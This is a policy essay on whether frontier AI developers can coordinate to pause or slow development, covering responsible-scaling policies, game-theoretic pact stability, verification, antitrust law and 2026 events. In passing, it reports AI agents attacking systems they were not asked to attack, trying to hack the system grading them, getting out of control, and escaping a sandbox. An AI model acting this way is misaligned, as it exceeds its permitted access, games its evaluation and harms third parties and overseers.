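The researcher then has to look at individual decisions, especially expensive ones. If a company delayed a profitable model because an auditor or a threshold required it, and internal records showed that it would otherwise have gone ahead, that would be good evidence of depth. A long run of releases in which no auditor ever objected would be ambiguous, because the models might all have been safe or the auditors might have had no power.

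The response to a breach would also help show whether these pledges hold because so few companies are involved. In the treaty games, a member stays in because the others would cut back if it left. If the pledges work the same way, the other four companies should react when one weakens its framework, as xAI did in 2025. They might demand an explanation, or loosen their own rules and say why. If they carry on as before, the most likely explanation is that their safety work never depended on xAI's promise.

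Another test, based on the Accord's line about future legislation, is whether a signatory supports such a law. A developer that accepts a real burden on condition that its rivals do the same should want a law that binds them all, while one that signed because the promise was easy to keep or forget has less reason to want its audits made compulsory. Support is weaker evidence than opposition, though, because an established company may also welcome rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford to follow.

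## Offers to pause if the others pause

None of the four pledges made one company's restraint depend on what its rivals did, but some developers have written such conditions into their own policies. Anthropic first promised to pause alone and now offers restraint mainly if its competitors show it too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

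In the standard treaty game, a promise like this leaves a developer much worse off. If one of five developers supplied its share of the full pact while the other four carried on as before, it would get a payoff of −3.5, compared with 4.5 if it had done nothing. Each of its rivals would get 8.5.

The promise was never quite unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through successive versions of the policy. The first version of the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

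In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* now in force (2026) calls this a collective action problem. If careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The policy adds that this has not happened yet.

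Besides citing competition, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. That gave it a weak case for asking rivals or governments to act. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models. Protection against the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably need help from national security agencies.

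The old policy had some effect on other companies. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by pausing, and Anthropic never paused under the policy, so no rival had to decide whether to follow.

### The conditions that replaced it

Anthropic still promises some things whatever its rivals do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Its more demanding promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up a large team of top researchers, and depend on the competition:

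- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
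- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The middle promise is the closest to a pact, and it requires every relevant competitor to take part. One careless developer releases Anthropic from it. The policy also leaves Anthropic to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. (In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too.)

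Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax. It now starts from weaker ones and will tighten them if others are strict or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can look equivalent because both end with strict safeguards when everyone is strict.

The outcome of a matching rule depends on how careful the developers are at the start. Suppose five developers each decide to be as careful next year as their least careful rival was this year. If they all start out careful or all start out careless, they stay that way. If four are careful and one is not, all five are careless within two years. The rule can preserve a good situation but cannot create one, so somebody has to move first or all have to move together.

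OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks contain the older kind of condition. According to METR's comparison of the versions in force in December 2025, OpenAI's required safeguards during the development of a model with "critical" capabilities, whether or not the company planned to release it. But the framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework calls frontier safety a global public good and says that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

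OpenAI's 2018 charter had gone further. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would reduce the number of competitors instead of slowing them all, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's offer, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies.

### The June 2026 offer

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's in-house research institute published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). The essay argues that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It adds that if there were a way to check that other developers near the frontier had really slowed down, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily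 pause" too.

Saying that one would "expect" to pause is weaker than promising to, and the condition that others pause too is hard to meet. The essay says a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called this an extremely complex form of arms control.

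The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted by Outlook Business, linked Anthropic's proposal to the coming share sale and said the company was promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take". The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, because other labs had moved towards stronger review of their models.

An offer to pause does not by itself show that a developer would comply. In the treaty game, a developer that plans to cheat benefits from its rivals' restraint just as an honest one does, so both would make the same offer. An offer becomes informative when the company takes on a burden to back it, for example by paying for inspectors, opening its data centres to them, or signing terms that would hurt it if it broke them. Still, even an unbacked offer from Anthropic removes one reason for rivals not to negotiate,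 the belief that it would refuse any pause.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for a joint pause, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), predates these offers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) summarises it. Under the plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and find ways to contain it. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

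Alaga and Schuett describe four versions:

| Version | Who decides on a pause | What holds it together |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer | Public pressure |
| Agreement | The developers jointly, under agreed conditions | A pact among them |
| Shared auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Each developer's contract with the auditor |
| Legal | The law | Government enforcement |

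The scheme reduces a developer's incentive to hide a dangerous capability it discovers. A developer that pauses alone for three months loses three months to its rivals, but if its report makes everyone pause for three months, its position relative to them stays the same.

But a developer whose model passed the tests loses three months because another developer's model failed. It will want to argue that its model is not "similar", and a developer that is well ahead may suspect a rival of failing on purpose. These disputes are a good reason to have a shared auditor, which can also compare confidential results without the companies showing them to each other. The voluntary version avoids the disputes because nobody has to stop, but for the same reason it may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs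 to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures and that no lab paused.

The versions with firmer commitments carry more legal risk under competition law, and they still need the developers to join.

### A clause that cancels the pact

In the five-developer treaty game, the full pact fails because a member gets 12.5 by staying and 16.5 by leaving, if the other four carry on. (The payoffs that follow are original calculations.)

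A minimum-participation clause removes the temptation to stay out by making the pact void unless all five join, so a developer that stays out gets only 4.5. Many treaties have such a clause, though most don't require everyone to join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including enough industrial countries to account for 55% of all industrial countries' 1990 emissions.

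A lower threshold would bring the original problem back. If the pact needs only four members, four will join for 9 each and the fifth will get 16.5. A developer that did not know whether it would be a member or the outsider could expect 10.5 on average, less than the 12.5 it would get if everyone joined. So before any developer has committed to staying out, all five should prefer a clause that requires everyone to join. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) studies this choice and finds that countries have good reason to adopt a threshold before they decide whether to join.

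The clause's weakness is that if one developer refuses to sign, the other four do better to drop it. They would get 9 each by forming a pact of four, instead of 4.5 each by keeping the clause.

A strict clause also gives the last signer a lot of bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it after the European Union agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. If there are five developers and the clause requires all five, each has the same power to hold out for concessions.

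The rival school that Tulkens defended includes the threat in its definition of stability. In *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1997), Chander and Tulkens assume that if a group breaks away from a full agreement, the remaining players will split up and act alone. If no group could do better by leaving, the agreement is in the "core". In the five-developer game, a breakaway group of four would get 9 each, a group of three 6.5, a pair 5 and a single developer 4.5. Each developer gets 12.5 under the full pact, so the pact is in the core.

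Splitting up would cost the four remaining developers half of what they have, but they might do it to bring the fifth back. Each would lose 4.5 in the year without a pact and gain 3.5 in every year after the fifth returned. That is worth doing if next year's payoff counts at least 56% as much as this year's. With ten developers the figure is 79%, so the threat to split up is easier to believe in a small group. But the leaver can also wait. It loses 8 for each year without a pact, but if the others resume the pact without it, it gains 4 a year for as long as they continue.

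### Groups that would not tolerate a free-rider

By this reasoning, people should abandon a strict condition as soon as it becomes costly. In experiments they often stick to it.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put students in groups of four. Each student could keep money or put it into a shared fund, where every unit paid 0.4 or 0.65 to each of the four, depending on the version. The students first chose whether to join an organisation that would make its members contribute everything. The members then saw how many had joined, and the organisation went ahead only if they all voted for it.

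With a return of 0.4, three members gain by contributing even if the fourth stays out, since each gets back 1.2 units for every unit it contributes. With a return of 0.65, two are enough. A purely self-interested member should therefore vote to go ahead without the others. But most of the organisations that went ahead included all four players, and members often voted down those that left somebody out because they were willing to lose money to deny an outsider a free ride.

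This is encouraging for a complete pact of four or five developers, because it suggests that the threat to cancel may be more credible than the payoffs imply. But members who vetoed a pact of three when the return was 0.4 gave up little, about a fifth of what each would have contributed. In the five-developer game, the four give up half of their payoff by cancelling, and much more if the pact would have prevented a catastrophe. A company might also struggle to explain to its shareholders and the public why it had abandoned a useful pact on principle.

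Other experiments found similar results on free-riding. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015) let players vote on a minimum-participation rule. Groups did well when the efficient rule required everyone to join, and less well when it would have let some players benefit without contributing. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) found that contributions rose when people could form a coalition. Coalitions were also larger when the public good was more valuable, the reverse of what the small-coalition paradox predicts. Making the benefit uncertain lowered contributions but did not affect coalition size, which is relevant because nobody knows how much a pause would reduce the risk from AI.

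In most of these experiments, a computer made members keep their word, so the results are evidence about whether people join a pact but provide little evidence about whether members would cheat on it.

### Asking for less

A pact can also attract members by demanding less of them. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation*, model countries that agree to weigh each other's interests, but less heavily than their own. In their model, less demanding agreements attract more members but achieve less per member and end sooner. They still produce more total welfare than demanding agreements with few members.

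The same idea works well in the standard treaty game. Suppose members give each other's benefits half the weight of their own. In a pact of five, each supplies 3 units instead of the ideal 5. If one leaves, the rest cut back to 2.5 each, and the leaver gets 10.5, the same as it got as a member. So the full pact holds, just as the pact of three did in the original game.

Members of the modest pact secure 75% of the possible gain, whereas the demanding pact of three secured 45%. This share falls as the number of developers grows, because members of a full pact can supply 3 units each whatever its size, while the ideal amount increases with the group. The modest pact secures 89% of the possible gain with four developers, 64% with six, 40% with ten and 4% with a hundred. It may be the least fragile way to take advantage of small numbers, because it needs no threat to abandon the pact.

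In laboratory experiments reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010), Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found that simply requiring less of members did not attract more of them. More people joined when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal was binding on all. People seemed to care about how the terms were set as well as what they were. In a similar AI pact, each developer would state how long a pause it would accept if everyone else did the same, and all of them would be held to the shortest answer.

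### Members who foresee the next departure

In the cases discussed so far, a developer thinking of leaving the pact assumes either that the others will stay or that the whole pact will collapse. A far-sighted developer would consider which others would leave after it did.

If one of five members leaves the pact, the remaining four get 9 each. Any one of them could then get 10.5 by leaving too, since a pact of three would survive. The first leaver should therefore expect to get 10.5, not the 16.5 it would get if the other four stayed. It gets 12.5 by staying, so it stays. The full pact holds without any special clause because one departure would give another member a reason to leave.

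The same reasoning applies to larger groups. A pact of k members is stable if each member does at least as well as it would outside the next smaller stable pact. In the standard game, this requires (k − 1)² to be at least 2s(s − 1), where s is the size of that smaller pact. Starting from a pair, the stable sizes up to ten are 2, 3, 5 and 8.

With four developers, a pact of three would hold, and with six, a pact of five would hold. Adding a fifth developer to a group of four can therefore turn an incomplete pact into a complete one. This odd result should not be taken too literally, because it depends on what the third member of a pact of three does, and that member is indifferent between staying and leaving. If it leaves, the stable sizes become 2, 4, 6 and 9.

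| Developers | Pact if the third member stays | Share of possible gain | Pact if the third member leaves | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 67% | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 4 | 75% |
| 6 | 5 | 80% | 6 | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 63% | 6 | 83% |
| 8 | 8 | 100% | 6 | 69% |
| 10 | 8 | 76% | 9 | 89% |

Either way, with four to ten developers, a pact secures at least 60% of the possible gain, and at most two developers stay out. Without foresight, a pact of three out of ten developers secures only 12% of that gain.

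Foresight helps large groups too. With a hundred players, the first version of the calculation gives a stable pact of 79. But foresight doesn't rescue every climate treaty, perhaps partly because players in a large group have to foresee so much more. A developer that leaves a pact of five has to predict only one further departure, and it knows the other members well. A country that leaves a pact of 79 has to predict that 23 others will follow before the process stops at 55, which is a far less plausible prediction.

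Even there, the second departure may be slow. Each of the four would like to be the next to leave but is worse off if another leaves first, and all four might prefer to keep their pact. Until one of them leaves, the first leaver has a payoff of 16.5. If the first leaver values next year at 90% of this year, leaving is worthwhile only if the four hold together for about four years; at 60%, one year is enough.

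Economists have studied this kind of stability in treaties since the 2000s. *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) confirmed that far-sighted countries can sustain large agreements as well as small ones when they face the same situation repeatedly. But when pollution builds up over time, large agreements survive only if the damage matters relatively little. A lead in AI builds up in much the same way, so the first developer to leave a pause may be far ahead by the time the others react.

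### Punishments the others would accept

If developers face the same choice every year, they can also punish a member that stays in the pact but secretly does less than it agreed to. The simplest threat is to end the pact for good. In the standard game, this threat works for any number of developers if they value next year at least half as much as this year.

That result becomes more useful when cheating takes time to discover. A developer that cheats then gains a fixed amount each year until the others find out, and loses the same amount each year afterwards. Cheating is worthwhile if more than half of the value of the future lies in the period before discovery. If each year has 0.9 times the weight of the year before, the others have more than six years to discover the cheating. If there is a one-in-three chance each year that somebody wins the race, the weight is at most two-thirds and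 they have at most about 20 months. If the chance is three in four, they have at most six months. The speed of detection therefore matters more than the number of developers.

But this assumes the punishers would end the pact, and Barrett argued that they would rather forgive the cheater. Under his alternative strategy, Getting-Even, the cheater makes amends by doing its full share for one period while the others do less.

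In the standard game with five developers, forgiving the cheat at once gives each of the others 12.5. They also get 12.5 each if the cheat supplies its full 5 units as amends while they cut back to 3 each. Cutting back further would leave them worse off than forgiving the cheat, so 3 units is the harshest punishment they would accept. But if the cheat refuses to make amends and supplies only 1 unit while the other four keep supplying 3 each, it also gets 12.5, so the punishment leaves it no worse off than it would be in the pact.

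| Developers | Payoff in the full pact | Payoff to a cheat that refuses to make amends | Weight needed on the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 18 | 20.5 | None is enough |

So the number of developers matters again once the punishers must be willing to accept the punishment. For N developers, the weight needed is (N − 1)/4. Three or four developers can sustain the full pact, five just fall short because they would need a weight of exactly 1, and six cannot sustain it. This limit is close to the one in the cartel models, though different payoffs would change it.

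A small change in the terms would make the pact of five hold. If a member that cheats has to supply 6 units as amends instead of 5, the others can cut back much further, and the pact holds at a weight of about 0.81. An agreement could set such a penalty in advance, as the longer-lasting cartels did with compensation. The penalty would not restrain a developer whose cheating had put it so far ahead that it no longer needed the others.

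### What verification would need

All of these arguments assume that developers can tell whether a rival has slowed down. Anthropic's June essay suggests that this would be hard today. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that continued in secret might take the lead. The essay cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about a complex technology, but adds that such verification systems and the trust behind them took decades to build.

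The most visible thing to check is computing power. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block uses that break an agreement. They list what this would take:

- a processor design that every party trusts, perhaps because rivals developed it together or because each side supplied its own overlapping component;
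- inspectors and cameras in the factories that make the processors;
- a register of chip factories, advanced chips and large data centres;
- limits on stockpiles of powerful chips that lack the processor.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Aarne and Petrie calculate that examining one in a thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices, and a chance of over 99% for a batch of 5,000. Sampling therefore works best against cheating on the scale of a large training run. It is much less useful against someone who needs to tamper with only one device, for example to smuggle out a finished model.

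Most of that system does not exist. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could be scaled up fairly quickly, and a pact among five companies might start with something simpler. Each company could show a shared auditor its electricity use, chip purchases and records of what its data centres were running. The auditor would have five companies to check, instead of the twenty separate arrangements needed if each company inspected the other four. Suppliers could also help, since a cloud company knows roughly how much computing power its customers use.

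Some kinds of progress would still be hard to detect. Researchers can find a better training method with modest experiments and save it until the pause ends. A developer can also run its existing models for longer, or use them to plan the next one, and to outsiders both look much like serving customers. A pact that limited only large training runs might be verifiable fairly soon, but it would slow the members down less than it appeared to. Checking for the other kinds of progress would require reading the companies' research logs, which contain the secrets they most want to keep from each other.

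## The September 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably paused too. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of three rival developers publicly agreed the same day. Frontier developers have probably never come closer to a deep pact, but they had not made one by early December.

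### The summer before

In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,386 employees at the latest count, described the pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for ways to coordinate in the future and did not call for a slower pace now.

Some developers had already slowed down for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its AI agents got out of control. OpenAI was the only leading lab that had disclosed such a pause before. A developer frightened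 by its own models will therefore slow down a little without a pact, so we can't credit coordination with all the caution that came later.

On 4 September the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter urging the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. This would have been a full pact, with joint terms and verification. Amodei's proposal eight days later was looser.

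### Three steps and one promise

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

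He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
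3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not directly slow anyone down. It is useful because evaluators with badges and company laptops could confirm whether a developer was keeping a later promise to slow down. They might see research plans and small experiments that an outsider counting chips would miss. The second step is the pact itself, for which Amodei did not propose a speed or a date. He warned that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

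OpenAI's Sam Altman replied within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also agreed that day. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported the call too, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

President Trump rejected the idea almost at once as a gift to China. On 14 September he called its premise a "sick conspiracy".

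### Meta's refusal

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call. He wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and faces "significant liability" if those models cause harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes his comment that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without first calling for everyone else to do the same. He also advised labs to use most of their computing power to serve people rather than race towards recursive self-improvement.

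This is an argument that safety is not much of a public good. If developers have to pay for the damage they cause, they have enough reason to be careful without an agreement with rivals. The argument works fairly well for a faulty product that harms a few thousand customers, but it is weak for a catastrophe that the company might not survive to pay for.

The table separates what each company's head said in September from what the company undertook to do.

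| Company | Response to the call | Commitment made in response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed | None reported |
| SpaceXAI | Agreed | None reported |
| Meta | Refused | None |

None of the five promised to train or release anything more slowly. (All of them signed the White House Accord later that month, but it does not limit speed either.)

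### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat some kinds of agreements, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves. The plaintiff then has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't argue that they had a good reason for it.

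A joint slowdown resembles a limit on output, since customers would get better models later than they otherwise would. Antitrust law can also apply to agreements to slow innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the same year. Unlike pollution controls, which protect the public, the technology AI developers would be delaying might endanger it.

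A safety motive may not protect the developers from antitrust liability. In the 1970s a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, reasoning that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

It is still uncertain how courts would rule on an agreement between AI developers, because they are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without looking at its effects. They also tend to be more lenient towards common safety standards than towards limits on output. Agreeing to host evaluators is therefore legally much safer for developers than agreeing not to train a larger model before June.

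The trouble is that the terms that would make a pact stable also make it look more like a cartel:

- Companies that slow down independently break no law, even if each is watching the others. A signed commitment supplies the proof of agreement that a plaintiff would otherwise lack.
- To verify a slowdown, companies may have to reveal their training schedules and computing power to each other, and courts treat exchanges of such information between competitors as a sign of collusion. A shared auditor that keeps the details confidential reduces this risk but does not remove it.
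- A penalty for leaving the pact looks like a cartel punishing a cheat.
- A company that offers to slow down only if its rivals do is saying that slowing down alone would be against its interests. Courts look for exactly this when they decide whether similar behaviour came from an agreement.

A minimum-participation clause would solve much of the free-riding problem among five developers, but it would also be excellent evidence for the plaintiffs.

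### The lawsuit and the exemption

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and seek an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptances. They don't allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

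The plaintiffs use the companies' caution about antitrust law against them, arguing that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

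The weak point of the consumers' case is the alleged agreement. Altman promised to host evaluators and Musk promised nothing, so a court may struggle to find a common plan to slow down. The lack of firm terms makes the pact less useful but strengthens the companies' defence. The consumers would also have to show that the agreement harmed them, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing better models.

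Triple damages might not deter companies of this size. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a year's slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. The subscribers lose $240 million, so triple damages come to $720 million. Each defendant could be liable for the whole amount, but a frontier developer could pay it. An injunction or the Sherman Act's criminal penalties for individual executives would do more to prevent a pact.

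Meta is not a defendant, so the legal cost falls only on companies that endorsed the slowdown. In the treaty game, even a small cost that falls only on members can reduce how many join.

The court had not certified a class as of 3 October, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). When the consumers filed their complaint, Congress had not enacted an exemption and no agency had issued a waiver. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to gain protection from competitors. Some of the administration's opponents were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks.

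Companies can still legally lobby the government together for a rule, even if it would restrict competition between them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which is at least six weeks, and that the company would extend it if its security and alignment work had not progressed far enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had started to keep its September promise.

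Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists other steps. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

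Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Moving senior researchers is probably the most convincing sacrifice, because the company loses their work for as long as they stay away. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But there were also rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

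Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could answer the question if Anthropic let them publish its earlier training plans.

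Its rivals have not announced matching delays. OpenAI came closest when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the competitive disadvantage was real, but it was responding to its own accident. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and prove that their safeguards are adequate before each further step. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

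Google DeepMind seemed to be moving in the opposite direction. A day before Amodei's announcement, it credited self-improvement for its Gemini model's latest leap, although Hassabis had endorsed a call in September to slow that process.

### How much time the steps buy

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of Anthropic's steps. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

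The figure is so low mainly because research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use them when pretraining starts. Amodei acknowledged this in a footnote, but wrote that smaller-scale research would recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay (quoted in Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The low figure may be compatible with his claim, because he was describing Anthropic's own schedule. Its next model could arrive weeks late without much delaying dangerous capabilities, which might come from another company or a later model.

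Waiting periods do more, because they apply to every new model and keep each one out of the research that produces the next.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every frontier model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
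| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Capabilities research capped at 15% of computing power | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's. They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

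*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the measure in the last row. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. In one example, a company cuts the share it spends on capabilities research from 64% to about 20% and raises the share it spends on serving customers from 19% to about 51%. This is the only measure in the table that comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. As a joint limit, it would also need firm terms and verification, so it would carry a high legal risk without government backing.

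Some critics thought Anthropic's offer was hardly worth making. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) likened the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h. Lifland, by contrast, thought the wait was useful practice for longer ones.

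In the standard treaty game, a developer supplies one unit of safety even without a pact, because it benefits from that unit itself, and would supply five units in a full pact of five. If the forecasts are roughly right, Anthropic's delay looks closer to one unit than to five. Its other steps may add to this, but nobody has estimated the effect of moving the staff.

### A law in place of a pact

Most of Amodei's second essay is about legislation. He wants a federal law requiring companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and host embedded evaluators. It would also slow recursive self-improvement, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly better model could help improve its successors. The fifth principle is pacing the frontier itself. Amodei would also let the government block training runs, internal use and releases that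 posed an unacceptable risk.

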